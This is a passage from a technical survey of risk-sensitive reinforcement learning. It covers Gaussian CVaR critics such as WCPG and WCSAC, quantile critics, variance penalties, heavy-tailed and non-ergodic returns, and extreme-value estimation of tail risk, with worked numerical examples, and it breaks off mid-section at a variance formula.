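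Elliptical distributions are the standard case in finance. Asset returns are elliptical if their joint density is constant along ellipsoids around their centre. Every portfolio with fixed weights then has a return distribution of the same shape, and portfolios differ only in mean and scale. The multivariate Gaussian is elliptical, and so is the multivariate Student's t distribution, which has heavy tails. Heavy tails therefore do not separate a CVaR method from a penalty on spread unless the policies also differ in the shape of their returns.

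Gaussian noise in a simulator does not guarantee Gaussian returns. The relevant distribution is that of the returns, which also depends on how the policy responds to the noise. A trader who sells everything after a fixed loss cuts off part of the return distribution, even if every asset price moves in Gaussian steps. A robot pushed by Gaussian gusts may stay upright or fall over, so its return distribution can have two peaks.

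### Three policies that change places

This constructed example compares three policies. Policy A has a Gaussian return with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Policy B's return is also Gaussian, with mean 95 and standard deviation 5. Policy C returns 101 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 99.99 and its standard deviation is 10.05, almost the same as A's. The figures below are calculated from these distributions.

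| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 82 | 73 |
| B | 95 | 5 | 86 | 82 |
| C | 99.99 | 10.05 | 91 | 0 |

C has the best CVaR at 0.1 and by far the worst at 0.01. At 0.1, failures make up a tenth of its tail, and the rest are episodes that returned 101. At 0.01, the tail contains only failures. C ranks first for tail shares above about 0.064 and last for those below about 0.046.

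The Gaussian formula gives C nearly the same CVaR as A, about 82 at 0.1 and 73 at 0.01. For C, the first estimate is 9 points too low and the second is 73 points too high. A Gaussian assumption can therefore err in either direction, depending on how the tail share compares with the frequency of failure.

The mean and standard deviation do put some limit on the error. Divide the outcomes into the worst fraction $a$, with mean $m_1$, and the rest, with mean $m_2$. The gap between the two groups contributes $a(1-a)(m_2-m_1)^2$ to the variance, which cannot exceed $\sigma^2$, so

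$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_a(R)\ \le\ \mu .$$

At 0.1, the lower bound is three standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.755 for a Gaussian. At 0.01, it is 9.95 standard deviations below, compared with 2.665, and C is exactly at that bound. The possible error from assuming a Gaussian therefore grows further into the tail.

The entropic measure distinguishes C from A. With $\beta=-0.1$, it gives A a score of 95, B 93.75 and C 46. The matching variance penalty, with a weight of 0.05, gives A and C almost the same score.

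### When long episodes look Gaussian

An episode's return is a sum of many rewards, so by the central limit theorem it is often nearly Gaussian. The theorem requires that no single reward dominates the total and that the rewards are at most weakly dependent, meaning that the link between two steps fades quickly as they get further apart. If each step affects only the next ten or so, an episode of 1,000 steps behaves roughly like a hundred independent blocks.

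The Gaussian formula is surprisingly accurate for HalfCheetah's speed penalty. If the robot speeds for the whole run, the worst tenth of runs averages 27.7 penalties by the exact binomial calculation and 27.4 by the Gaussian formula. For the worst hundredth, the figures are 32.1 and 31.3. The two agree because each run contains many random penalties, which makes their total close to Gaussian. The formula is less accurate for a robot that exceeds the limit for only a few steps.

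Returns can be far from Gaussian when episodes end early. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, with a 0.1% chance at each step of a fall that ends the episode. About 37% of episodes reach the end, and the rest stop at points spread over the whole run. The mean return is about 632 and the standard deviation about 359. From these, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR at 0.01 of −325, even though the return can never be negative. The correct value is about 5.

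An unrecoverable failure has a similar effect even when the episode continues. If a stuck robot loses a point on every remaining step, one event determines hundreds of later rewards, and the dependence between steps does not weaken as they get further apart.

Conditions that last for a whole episode can also keep returns from becoming Gaussian. In the loading yard, one shift in ten is crowded from start to finish. As shifts get longer, the cost difference between crowded and quiet shifts grows in proportion to their length, while independent step-by-step noise grows only with the square root of the length. The two groups therefore move further apart relative to the noise, making the distribution less Gaussian.

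Strong discounting reduces the number of rewards that contribute much to the return. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a long sum of independent rewards averages out about as well as an undiscounted sum of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of them. That is 199 rewards for $\gamma=0.99$ but only 19 for $\gamma=0.9$, however long the episode lasts. The discounted returns that a critic predicts may therefore be clearly non-Gaussian even if the undiscounted totals in the final test are close to Gaussian. The same problem arises near the end of an episode, when only a few rewards remain.

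### WCPG and its bounded losses

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* introduced WCPG, an algorithm whose critic predicts the mean and variance of the future return for each state and action. WCPG assumes the return is Gaussian, computes CVaR in closed form from these two numbers, and updates the policy to increase CVaR. The policy also takes as input the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over. WCPG draws this share at random for each training episode, so one network can drive cautiously or boldly depending on the share it is given.

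WCPG uses a Gaussian mainly for speed. It needs a CVaR value for every recorded step in every update, and estimating each one by sampling would take far too long. Worst Cases Policy Gradients also argues that a light-tailed distribution is less restrictive when losses are bounded, as in its driving tasks, where the worst outcome is a collision with a penalty of 50. It adds that the distribution for a given state can still have several peaks because the Gaussian applies to each action separately.

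Policy C can never lose more than 101, so it shows that bounded losses are not enough. The paper's own rewards give a similar result. A left turn completed in $n$ steps gives a reward of $50e^{-n/50}+10$, or about 28 for 50 steps. If 2% of attempts end in a collision instead, the true CVaR at 0.02 is −50, but the Gaussian formula gives approximately zero, even with the correct mean and variance.

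WCPG did produce cautious drivers. The experimenters trained it on a left turn across oncoming traffic and on a motorway merge, then tested it in faster and denser traffic. On the left turn, it had no collisions in 100 trials per condition at tail shares of 0.3 and below, while PPO, a standard risk-neutral method, crashed in 15% to 49% of trials. On the merge at a tail share of 0.02, WCPG crashed in at most 1% of trials but completed the manoeuvre in only 1% to 7%, although it had completed every merge in its training traffic. These results show that penalising predicted spread makes a driver more careful, sometimes to the point of not merging. They are weak evidence that the critic's CVaR values were accurate, because the experiment did not compare those values with the actual tail of returns.

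### The car that drove too fast

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested WCPG on a task where the right answer is easy to calculate. A car starts from rest and must travel a distance of 2.5 as quickly as possible. In each time step of 0.1, the agent chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1. The reward is

$$R_t=-10+370\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{goal reached}\}-25\cdot\mathbf 1\{v_t>1\}\cdot B_t ,$$

where $v_t$ is the speed and $B_t$ equals 1 with probability 0.2, drawn afresh at each step. The penalty represents a crash or a speeding fine. An episode ends at the goal or after 400 steps.

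The table compares WCPG with RAAC and D4PG. RAAC is O-RAAC without its imitation component, and its critic learns quantiles. RAAC and WCPG were both trained to maximize CVaR at 0.1, while D4PG is risk-neutral. Each method had five training runs, followed by 1,000 test interactions, and the results are averaged over the runs.

| Method | CVaR at 0.1 | Mean return | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
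|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| WCPG | 15.8 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG | 15.6 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |

RAAC stayed below the speed limit, while WCPG accelerated all the way and did no better on CVaR than the risk-neutral method. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute WCPG's result to its Gaussian assumption. They report that WCPG underestimated the variance of fast driving and so overestimated its CVaR, and they add that a sum of so few random penalties is not close to Gaussian. This does not necessarily mean that WCPG failed because a Gaussian has the wrong tail.

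The task's numbers do not support that conclusion. At full acceleration, the car needs 23 steps and is above the limit for 12 of them. The reported 24 and 13 probably include one extra state. The return without penalties would be $370-230=140$. Penalties reduce it by 60 on average, giving a mean of 80, which matches the measured 79.8. The number of penalties has a binomial distribution, and the exact CVaR at 0.1 is 15.9, also very close to the measurements.

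The true standard deviation is $25\sqrt{12\times0.2\times0.8}\approx34.6$, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about $80-1.755\times34.6\approx19$. Using the reported 13 risky steps and the measured mean instead gives about 16.5. Both figures are close to the true value and far below RAAC's 48, so a Gaussian critic with the correct variance would have ranked RAAC's policy higher. It would have ranked an ideal careful policy higher still, since a car that accelerates to a speed of exactly 1 and holds it reaches the goal in 30 steps and earns 70 without any risk.

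A Gaussian critic would score fast driving above 48 only if it estimated the standard deviation at below about 18, roughly half its true value. A learned variance can be that far off, because WCPG's update computes it by subtracting the square of the predicted mean from another large number. At the start of the task, the true mean is 80 and the true variance is 1,200. If the critic predicts a mean of 84 and everything else is correct, the subtraction removes an extra 656, more than half the variance.

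Another possible explanation is an error in the CVaR formula. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* prints the factor as $\phi(a)/\Phi(a)$, but the correct expression is $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(a))/a$. At a tail share of 0.1, the printed version equals 0.735 instead of 1.755. A program that used it would give fast driving a score of about 54.5, above RAAC's 48, even with a perfect variance estimate. The code used in the car experiment may not match the printed formula. Either way, a mistaken estimate or formula is a more likely cause than the difference between a binomial tail and a Gaussian one, which accounts for about 3 points of the 32-point gap.

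Armengol Urpí and colleagues also tested an offline version, O-WCPG, on the walking robots, and they suggest that non-Gaussian returns might explain its poor CVaR. But on Hopper's medium data, O-WCPG had a mean return of only 69, under a twentieth of O-RAAC's, and lasted 100 of a possible 500 steps. The robot was failing at the basic task, so the shape of the tail can explain only part of the result. HalfCheetah allows a clearer comparison because its runs have a fixed length. On its medium data, O-WCPG had a mean of 316 and a CVaR of 76, close to the risk-neutral O-D4PG's 341 and 66, so the Gaussian critic again led to roughly the behaviour expected of an agent that ignores risk, as it did with the car.

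### Gaussian costs and quantile critics

The Gaussian approach soon spread from returns to safety costs. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) added a safety critic to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. The critic predicts the mean and variance of the future cost and estimates CVaR as $\mu+k_a\sigma$. The algorithm changes the weight on safety according to whether this estimate is within the budget. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, presents WCSAC as a way to reduce the risk from heavy-tailed costs, although a Gaussian has a light tail.

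For costs, a Gaussian estimate can lead an agent to accept a policy that it should reject. Suppose the robot in the loading yard has 39 violations on one shift in ten and none on the others. The mean is 3.9 and the standard deviation is 11.7. The Gaussian estimate of CVaR at 0.1 is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations, or 24.4, which is just within a budget of 25. The true value is 39. Replacing 1.755 with 3, the largest factor possible at this tail share, would give exactly 39 here and would never underestimate CVaR if the mean and variance were correct. However, it would make the agent too cautious whenever costs were close to Gaussian.

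Yang, Simão and colleagues later compared the Gaussian critic with one that learns the quantiles of the cost (*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, 2023). They describe the Gaussian critic as easy to implement but liable to underestimate the safety cost. This fits the yard example, in which the rare bad shifts are much worse than a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would suggest. The agent with the quantile critic behaved more conservatively and controlled risk well in complex environments. However, an agent can be more conservative without being more accurate, so its safer behaviour does not by itself show that the quantile critic estimated the tail better.

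Quantile critics have since become common in safe reinforcement learning. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute this to sparse costs, which make it important to learn the tails. Their method combines the quantiles predicted by several cost critics and discards the lowest, because training tends to make the critics underestimate costs.

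Learning quantiles removes the assumption about the distribution's shape, but rare outcomes are still hard to estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that if a critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $\delta$, its CVaR can be off by as much as $\delta/\sqrt a$, where $a$ is the share of outcomes in the tail. That is about $3.2\delta$ for $a = 0.1$ and $10\delta$ for $a = 0.01$, so a critic can fit most of the distribution well and still be far off in the tail. A Gaussian critic also does not always fail in practice. In locomotion tests by Tetteh and Fleming, WCSAC, which uses a Gaussian critic, kept its tail cost within budget in every training run on two of four robots.

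### Where penalising variance prevents losses

A variance penalty can work well even when returns are far from Gaussian. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Abdin (2026) simulated a spacecraft that inspects satellites in low Earth orbit. The spacecraft starts at one of five targets and has 25 days to visit as many of the others as it can. An ordinary inspection always earns the target's value, between 1 and 4. A high-risk inspection earns 2.5 more if it succeeds, but has a 15% chance of failing and losing 8.

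The planner learns 200 quantiles of the return for each possible next target. It then reduces them to a mean and a variance, and picks the target that maximizes the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Abdin trained three planners for each value of $\lambda$ and tested all of them on the same 4,000 simulated missions.

| Planner | Mean return | Variance | Worst-decile threshold | Missions with a negative return |
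|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| $\lambda=0.3$ | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

Setting $\lambda=0.3$ reduced the planner's mean return by about a quarter and its share of loss-making missions by about 40%. A variance penalty also counts against unusually good results, but in this task most of the variance comes from failures. For example, a high-risk target with a value of 2.5 yields 5 on success and −8 on failure. The outcome has a variance of 21.5, 85% of which comes from failures. An ordinary inspection has a known reward, so the planner can reduce the variance of its next inspection only by avoiding a possible failure. Abdin did not test a CVaR planner, so the study does not show whether one would have prevented more losses.

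Abdin also calculated the best possible trade-off between mean and variance by checking every admissible order of visits. The resulting policies had slightly higher mean returns than the learned ones at almost the same variance, but they had negative returns more often. At a variance of about 20, the calculated policy had a negative return on 11.6% of missions, compared with 7.5% for the learned one. At a variance of about 28, the figures were 14.2% and 10.0%.

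The difference comes from which variance each method reduces. The calculated policies minimise variance across all missions, including the harmless variation between missions with valuable, easily reached targets and missions without them. They can meet a variance requirement partly by evening out those differences while still making risky inspections. The learned planner accounts only for the uncertainty that remains from its current position, most of which comes from inspections that might fail.

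## Heavy tails and rare extreme losses

Penalising variance only makes sense if the variance is finite, and for some heavy-tailed losses it is not. A loss $X$ has a power-law tail if, for large $x$,

$$\Pr(X>x)\approx c\,x^{-\kappa},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa$ is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. With an index of 3, doubling the threshold makes it eight times less likely that a loss exceeds it, however far out in the tail the threshold already is. By comparison, a Gaussian loss is over a million times less likely to exceed six standard deviations than three.

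The index determines which moments exist. For a non-negative loss,

$$\mathbb{E}[X^p]=\int_0^\infty p\,x^{p-1}\Pr(X>x)\,dx ,$$

and with a power-law tail this integral is finite only when $p<\kappa$.

| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Finite | Finite | Finite |
| Above 2, up to 4 | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
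| 1 or below | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

When the tail index is 2 or below, a mean-variance agent cannot rank policies with such tails, because their variance is infinite and they all score infinitely badly. The sample variance from any finite set of episodes is still finite, but it tends to grow as episodes are added. Exponential utility fails even when the variance is finite, because the exponential grows faster than any power of the loss. This makes the entropic risk measure of a power-law loss infinite at every tail index and every degree of risk aversion.

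As tails get heavier, sample means become unreliable even while the true mean is still finite. Halving the typical error of a sample mean takes four times as many episodes when the variance is finite, but about $2^{\kappa/(\kappa-1)}$ times as many when the tail index $\kappa$ is between 1 and 2. That is 8 times as many for an index of 1.5 and 2,048 times as many for an index of 1.1. CVaR is also an average, so it exists only when the index is above 1, and its estimates become unreliable in the same way. Value at risk always exists, because it depends only on where the tail begins.

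### Why adding a heavy tail is not enough

An experimenter might try to make a test harder by replacing Gaussian returns with heavy-tailed ones. Student's t distribution is a common choice, and its tail index equals its number of degrees of freedom, $\nu$. After scaling to unit variance, its CVaR at level $a$ lies

$$\frac{f_\nu(t_a)}{a}\cdot\frac{\nu+t_a^2}{\nu-1}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{\nu}}$$

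standard deviations from the mean, where $f_\nu$ is the unscaled density and $t_a$ its $a$-quantile. The table compares three degrees of freedom with the Gaussian.

| Tail share | Gaussian | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 1.68 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 4.04 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 8.90 |

The heavy-tailed policy scores as slightly safer on CVaR at 0.1, the usual metric. If both policies have a mean return of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the heavy-tailed policy, whose returns follow a t distribution, scores 83.2 and the Gaussian policy scores 82.4. At 0.001 they score 11 and 66. The Gaussian policy scores higher at levels below about 0.08. With equal variance, the t distribution has more outcomes close to the mean and far from it, but fewer at moderate distances, where much of the worst tenth lies.

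An experimenter who replaces Gaussian noise with t-distributed noise without matching the variance changes both the spread and the shape of the tails. An unscaled t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a CVaR at 0.1 that is 2.91 units from its mean, so it looks much riskier than a standard Gaussian, but most of that difference comes from its larger spread.

Adding the noise at every step also hides the tail. If an episode's return is the sum of 100 independent t-distributed rewards, most of the return distribution is close to Gaussian. The power law appears only beyond about three standard deviations, in roughly the worst 0.1% of episodes, so a test with 100 episodes will usually contain no such episodes.

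### Learning from heavy-tailed rewards

A heavy tail can also prevent an agent from learning which action is better on average. In *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk*, Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav (2020) tested this on a problem with two states and two actions. In each state, the better action has an expected reward of 2 and the other has an expected reward of 1.5. The agent's choices do not affect the next state. Its goal is to maximise expected reward, so the experiment tests learning rather than risk aversion.

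The generator had three versions. The first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second used a t distribution with scale 1 and 1.1 degrees of freedom, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. The third drew from the 1970–2019 daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

Bossaerts and colleagues ran each method 100 times. Each run had 200 episodes of 100 steps, with exploration only in the first ten episodes. A run counted as a success if the agent had the right policy at the end of every episode after the first ten. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the two states.

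| Method | Gaussian | t, 1.1 degrees of freedom | S&P 500 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | 67% | 1% | 42% |
| Distributional learning with a histogram | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Separate reward estimate, sample mean | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| Separate reward estimate, maximum likelihood | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Temporal-difference learning updates a running estimate of each action's value, so one extreme reward can move a nearly correct estimate far from the true value. The last two methods store past rewards and estimate their mean separately from the value of later steps. The last method also fits a t distribution by maximum likelihood, which gives outliers little weight.

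The benefit of that final step, maximum likelihood estimation, depended on the noise. It raised the success rate from 16% to 80% under the t distribution but added nothing with S&P 500 returns. When Bossaerts and colleagues fitted a t distribution to the S&P 500 data, they obtained 3.29 degrees of freedom, which implies a much lighter tail than in their artificial test, where they used 1.1. Far out in the tail, doubling a threshold makes exceeding it about a tenth as likely with 3.29 degrees of freedom, but about half as likely with 1.1. The maximum-likelihood method also used the correct number of degrees of freedom, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment would not know.

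Temporal-difference learning did better in the S&P 500 test than its 42% success rate on the strict criterion suggests. On average, it had the right policy at the end of 99% of episodes, but it failed the criterion because it occasionally switched policies. Under the t distribution, the average was about 55%, little better than guessing. The histogram method did badly even with Gaussian rewards, so its failure is weak evidence about heavy tails. Bossaerts and colleagues attribute the failure to the histogram's fixed range of −30 to 30.

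### What financial returns look like

Financial prices provide long records of real extremes, so finance is a natural source of realistic tails. The standard description is Rama Cont's 2001 list of "stylized facts", which *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023) quotes and re-examines. According to the list, returns have heavy tails, and share prices show large falls but not equally large rises. Volatile days also cluster, and correcting for this clustering makes the tails lighter, but they remain heavy.

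Returns on different days nevertheless show almost no linear correlation, as *Analysis of short term price trends in daily stock-market index data* (2012) notes. That paper adds that no market model from before 1990 reproduced all these features. Returns drawn independently each day from a t distribution reproduce the heavy tails and the lack of correlation, but not the asymmetry or the clustering. Drawing past S&P 500 returns at random preserves any asymmetry but also loses the clustering, and it cannot produce a daily loss larger than the largest on record.

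Using real prices in their original order avoids these problems, but the reward formula can still remove the tail. In *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) trained agents to trade European gas contracts with data from 2017 to 2022. The reward is the agent's position multiplied by the day's price change, divided by the standard deviation of the last ten price changes, including the current one. If a jump is far larger than the other nine changes, dividing it by the standard deviation gives a little over 3, however large the jump. An ordinary shock and a historic one can therefore produce nearly the same reward, although their effects on the trader's money differ greatly.

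Hêche and colleagues compared three distributional algorithms, C51, QR-DQN and IQN, over four 90-day test periods. They measured risk as the share of highly volatile days on which the agent held a large position. Training for CVaR at 0.7, which is mild risk aversion, lowered that share from 43% to 32% for C51 and from 61% to 45% for IQN, but raised it from 50% to 67% for QR-DQN.

The averages hide large reversals, such as in the second period, when C51's share rose from zero to 53%. All the percentages for that period are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests they are based on only about 15 volatile days. The measure also records exposure instead of losses, and the profit figures leave out transaction costs. The study is therefore limited evidence that CVaR training protects a trader from extreme price moves.

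*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) audited the same three algorithms on Atari games and simplified versions of those games, comparing the algorithms' predictions with 9.6 million simulated continuations. In the 2% of cases with the largest predicted risk trade-offs, the simulations refuted 66% to 84% of the predictions. Large claims are easier to refute than small ones, so the paper also tested predictions shuffled among game positions. The real predictions were no better than the shuffled ones at assigning the largest trade-offs to the right positions.

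### Extrapolating with peaks over threshold

Estimating a far tail directly wastes most of the data. With 2,000 episodes, CVaR at 0.002 is the average of only the four largest losses. Peaks over threshold, a four-step method from the statistics of extremes, uses moderately large losses to estimate the very large ones.

1. Choose a threshold $u$, and let $p_u$ be the share of losses above it.
2. Subtract $u$ from each of those losses to obtain the excesses.
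3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, with shape $\xi$ and scale $b$:

$$\Pr(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{b}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

4. For a tail share $a$ smaller than $p_u$, and $\xi\neq0$, compute

$$\mathrm{VaR}_a=u+\frac b\xi\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{a}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_a=\frac{\mathrm{VaR}_a+b-\xi u}{1-\xi}.$$

The tail follows a power law with index $1/\xi$ if the shape $\xi$ is positive, is exponential if $\xi$ is zero, and has an upper limit if $\xi$ is negative. The CVaR formula holds only for $\xi<1$, because the tail's mean is infinite when $\xi$ is 1 or more. The method relies on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. This distribution may fit the excesses poorly if the threshold is low, but a high threshold leaves few excesses to fit.

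The CVaR estimate is sensitive to the shape parameter. Suppose 10% of losses exceed a threshold of 50, the fitted scale is 20 and the target is CVaR at 0.002. A shape of 0.4 gives a CVaR of about 399, while shapes of 0.3 and 0.5 give about 291 and 576. With a few hundred losses above the threshold, the shape can easily be uncertain by 0.1 in either direction.

### Training policies on an extrapolated tail

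*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) builds this estimate into a training algorithm called POTPG. At each update, the algorithm uses a goodness-of-fit test to choose among 20 thresholds. If none is acceptable, it uses the ordinary average of the worst episodes instead. POTPG changes the policy's parameters one at a time to measure the effect on the estimated CVaR, so it suits only policies with few parameters.

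Their first experiment draws the episodic cost directly from a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The policy is a single number $\theta$, which sets the scale to $(\theta-0.4)^2+2$. POTPG approached the best $\theta$, 0.4, faster than the ordinary method at all three shapes, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier.

This generator favours the method, as Davar and colleagues acknowledge by calling it an ideal case. It makes the approximation exact at every threshold. It also makes the choice of policy easier than the target suggests, because $\theta$ changes only the scale, so the policy with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest mean and median. An agent could find that policy by minimising the median cost, which is easy to estimate, without estimating the tail. The experiment therefore compares two ways of estimating CVaR on a problem where reducing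 risk does not require giving up average performance.

The second experiment is a fairer test. A financial institution has sold an option and must pay out if a share price rises. Each week it adjusts a portfolio that offsets part of this risk, and the policy decides how much of one kind of exposure to remove. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several policies and estimated that removing about 60% of the exposure gives the lowest CVaR at 0.001. POTPG came closer to 60% than the ordinary method did, especially with 1,000 paths per update, when the ordinary method estimates CVaR from only the worst path. Neither method converged to the best value, even with 10,000 paths per update.

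The share returns in that simulation follow a normal-inverse Gaussian distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian but has no power-law tail. With the parameters used, the share price has an upper tail index of about 46, so all the moments that matter in practice are finite. The result supports using peaks over threshold when tail observations are scarce, but the simulation does not test the method on losses with infinite variance.

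*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended the method to neural networks by calculating all the parameter changes at once. Its small test again drew costs from a generalised Pareto distribution in which only the scale depends on the policy. With 2,000 costs per update and CVaR at 0.01, the new and ordinary methods converged to the correct answer along similar paths.

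Their main test uses another option, which pays out if a share that starts at 100 ends above 140 after 63 trading days. The price usually moves in small Gaussian steps, but about 2.5% of paths contain a jump, typically of nearly 50%. Both methods trained the same network to minimise CVaR at 0.001. The extrapolating method improved faster during roughly the first 15 rounds of training and varied less between runs, but after about 20 rounds the two had similar CVaR on validation data.

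Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the trained policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths selected for option payouts in the top 0.1%. The table gives the hedging losses.

| Test paths | Statistic | Ordinary CVaR | Peaks over threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary | Largest loss | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Selected | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
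| Selected | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Selected | Largest loss | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The large gain on the selected paths does not show that CVaR fell by the same amount. All of these paths end with a steep rise in the share price, so a policy that held more of the share would lose less on them but more when the price fell. CVaR at 0.001 averages each policy's own worst paths, which may not be the selected ones, so the means of 17.49 and 10.03 are only lower bounds on CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also warn against reading the gain as an equal reduction in overall risk.

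They also varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000, which raised the number in the worst 0.1% from 50 to 400. The gain on selected paths persisted throughout. It should have shrunk if scarce tail data were the whole explanation.

The deep version of the algorithm also restricts the fitted shape parameter to between zero and just under one half, so it cannot represent losses with infinite variance or a fixed maximum.

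### When losses have an upper limit

Many safety costs have a maximum. The robot in the loading yard can commit at most 1,000 violations in a shift of 1,000 steps, and its owner can lose at most one robot. Every moment of a bounded loss is finite, so one could object that heavy tails are irrelevant to these costs.

The objection is correct about the moments. An extrapolated CVaR of 1,400 violations in that shift would be plainly wrong. But a bounded loss can still have a bad tail, as with the left-turn collisions, so the important question becomes how much probability lies near the limit. Suppose the robot usually has five violations, but with probability $q$ it gets stuck among people and has 1,000. For $q$ up to 0.1,

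$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)=5+\frac{995\,q}{0.1}.$$

CVaR is about 15 at $q=0.001$, within the budget of 25, but about 105 at $q=0.01$. The policy exceeds the budget once $q$ passes 0.002, so a generator that misstates this probability by a factor of two can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the policy meets the budget.

The limit may also depend on the experimenter's choices. For example, a power-law cost with a minimum of 1 and an index of 1.5, capped at the length of the episode, has a variance of about 115 when the cap is 1,000 and about 388 when it is 10,000. The mean barely changes, from 2.94 to 2.98. A variance penalty that worked well in short episodes could therefore be far too strong in longer ones. The price of a robot limits what its owner pays to replace it, but doesn't limit the harm it can do to people.

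### Averages carried by rare winners

Rare extreme gains can also distort a comparison. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses a repeated coin toss in which the agent starts with 100. Heads increases its wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, since $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$. But a typical run has about as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$.

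Such rewards are non-ergodic, meaning the average over many episodes differs from the average over time within one long episode. After 1,000 tosses, expected wealth is about $10^{23}$ and median wealth about $10^{-21}$. The expectation comes mostly from runs with around 714 heads, and the probability of getting that many is below one in $10^{42}$. Wealth after a fixed number of tosses is bounded, so its mean and variance are finite, but no simulation could estimate that mean from ordinary samples.

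Baumann and colleagues let an agent choose what fraction of its wealth to bet on each toss. They trained it with PPO, first on the change in wealth and then on the change in log wealth. Betting everything maximises expected wealth, while betting a quarter maximises expected log wealth and therefore long-run growth.

| Trained on | Median, 100 runs | Mean, 100 runs | Mean, 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
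| Wealth | 0.00025 | 115 | about 48,000 |
| Logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 | Not reported |

Over 100 test runs, the agent trained on the logarithm of wealth had a higher mean and median than the agent trained on wealth itself. Over a million runs, the agent trained on wealth had a mean about three times the other agent's mean over 100 runs, even though almost all of its runs ended in ruin, because the larger test included some of that agent's rare successes.

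CVaR also protects against ruin here, but it leads to a smaller bet. Under a Gaussian approximation for the number of heads, the fixed fraction that maximises CVaR at 0.1 after 1,000 tosses is about 14%, compared with 25% for the logarithm. The logarithm suits this game because each gain or loss is proportional to current wealth. That reason would not apply to a robot that earns one point per parcel regardless of its earlier score, because its rewards add instead of multiplying.

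## Violations that cluster within an episode

An episode's total loss can be very large even if no single loss is, because small violations can cluster within the episode. A generator that draws each violation independently almost never produces such an episode.

### Many small penalties or one large one

If the HalfCheetah robot speeds for all 200 steps of a run, with an independent 0.1 chance of losing 70 points at each step, its total loss has a mean of 1,400, a standard deviation of about 297 and a CVaR at 0.1 of about 1,940. If the robot instead has a single 0.1 chance per run of breaking and losing 14,000 points, the mean is still 1,400, but the standard deviation is 4,200 and the CVaR at 0.1 is 14,000.

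The gap between the mean and CVaR determines how differently a risk-averse agent should behave. Suppose speeding earns $G$ extra points per run. A risk-neutral agent should speed if $G$ is above 1,400. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.1 should speed only if $G$ is above 1,940 with independent penalties, or above 14,000 with a single breakage. With independent penalties, the two agents therefore disagree only in the narrow range between 1,400 and 1,940, and a risk-neutral agent that counted each penalty as 97 points instead of 70 would make the same choice as the CVaR agent. The independent version mostly tests whether an agent avoids a penalty that is large on average.

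### A small correlation over many steps

Most hazards fall between these two extremes. Suppose an episode has $n$ steps and each has probability $p$ of a violation. Let $r$ be the intraclass correlation, here the average correlation between violations on two different steps of the same episode. Each step contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the episodic cost $C$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of steps contributes $r\,p(1-p)$. The total is

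$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

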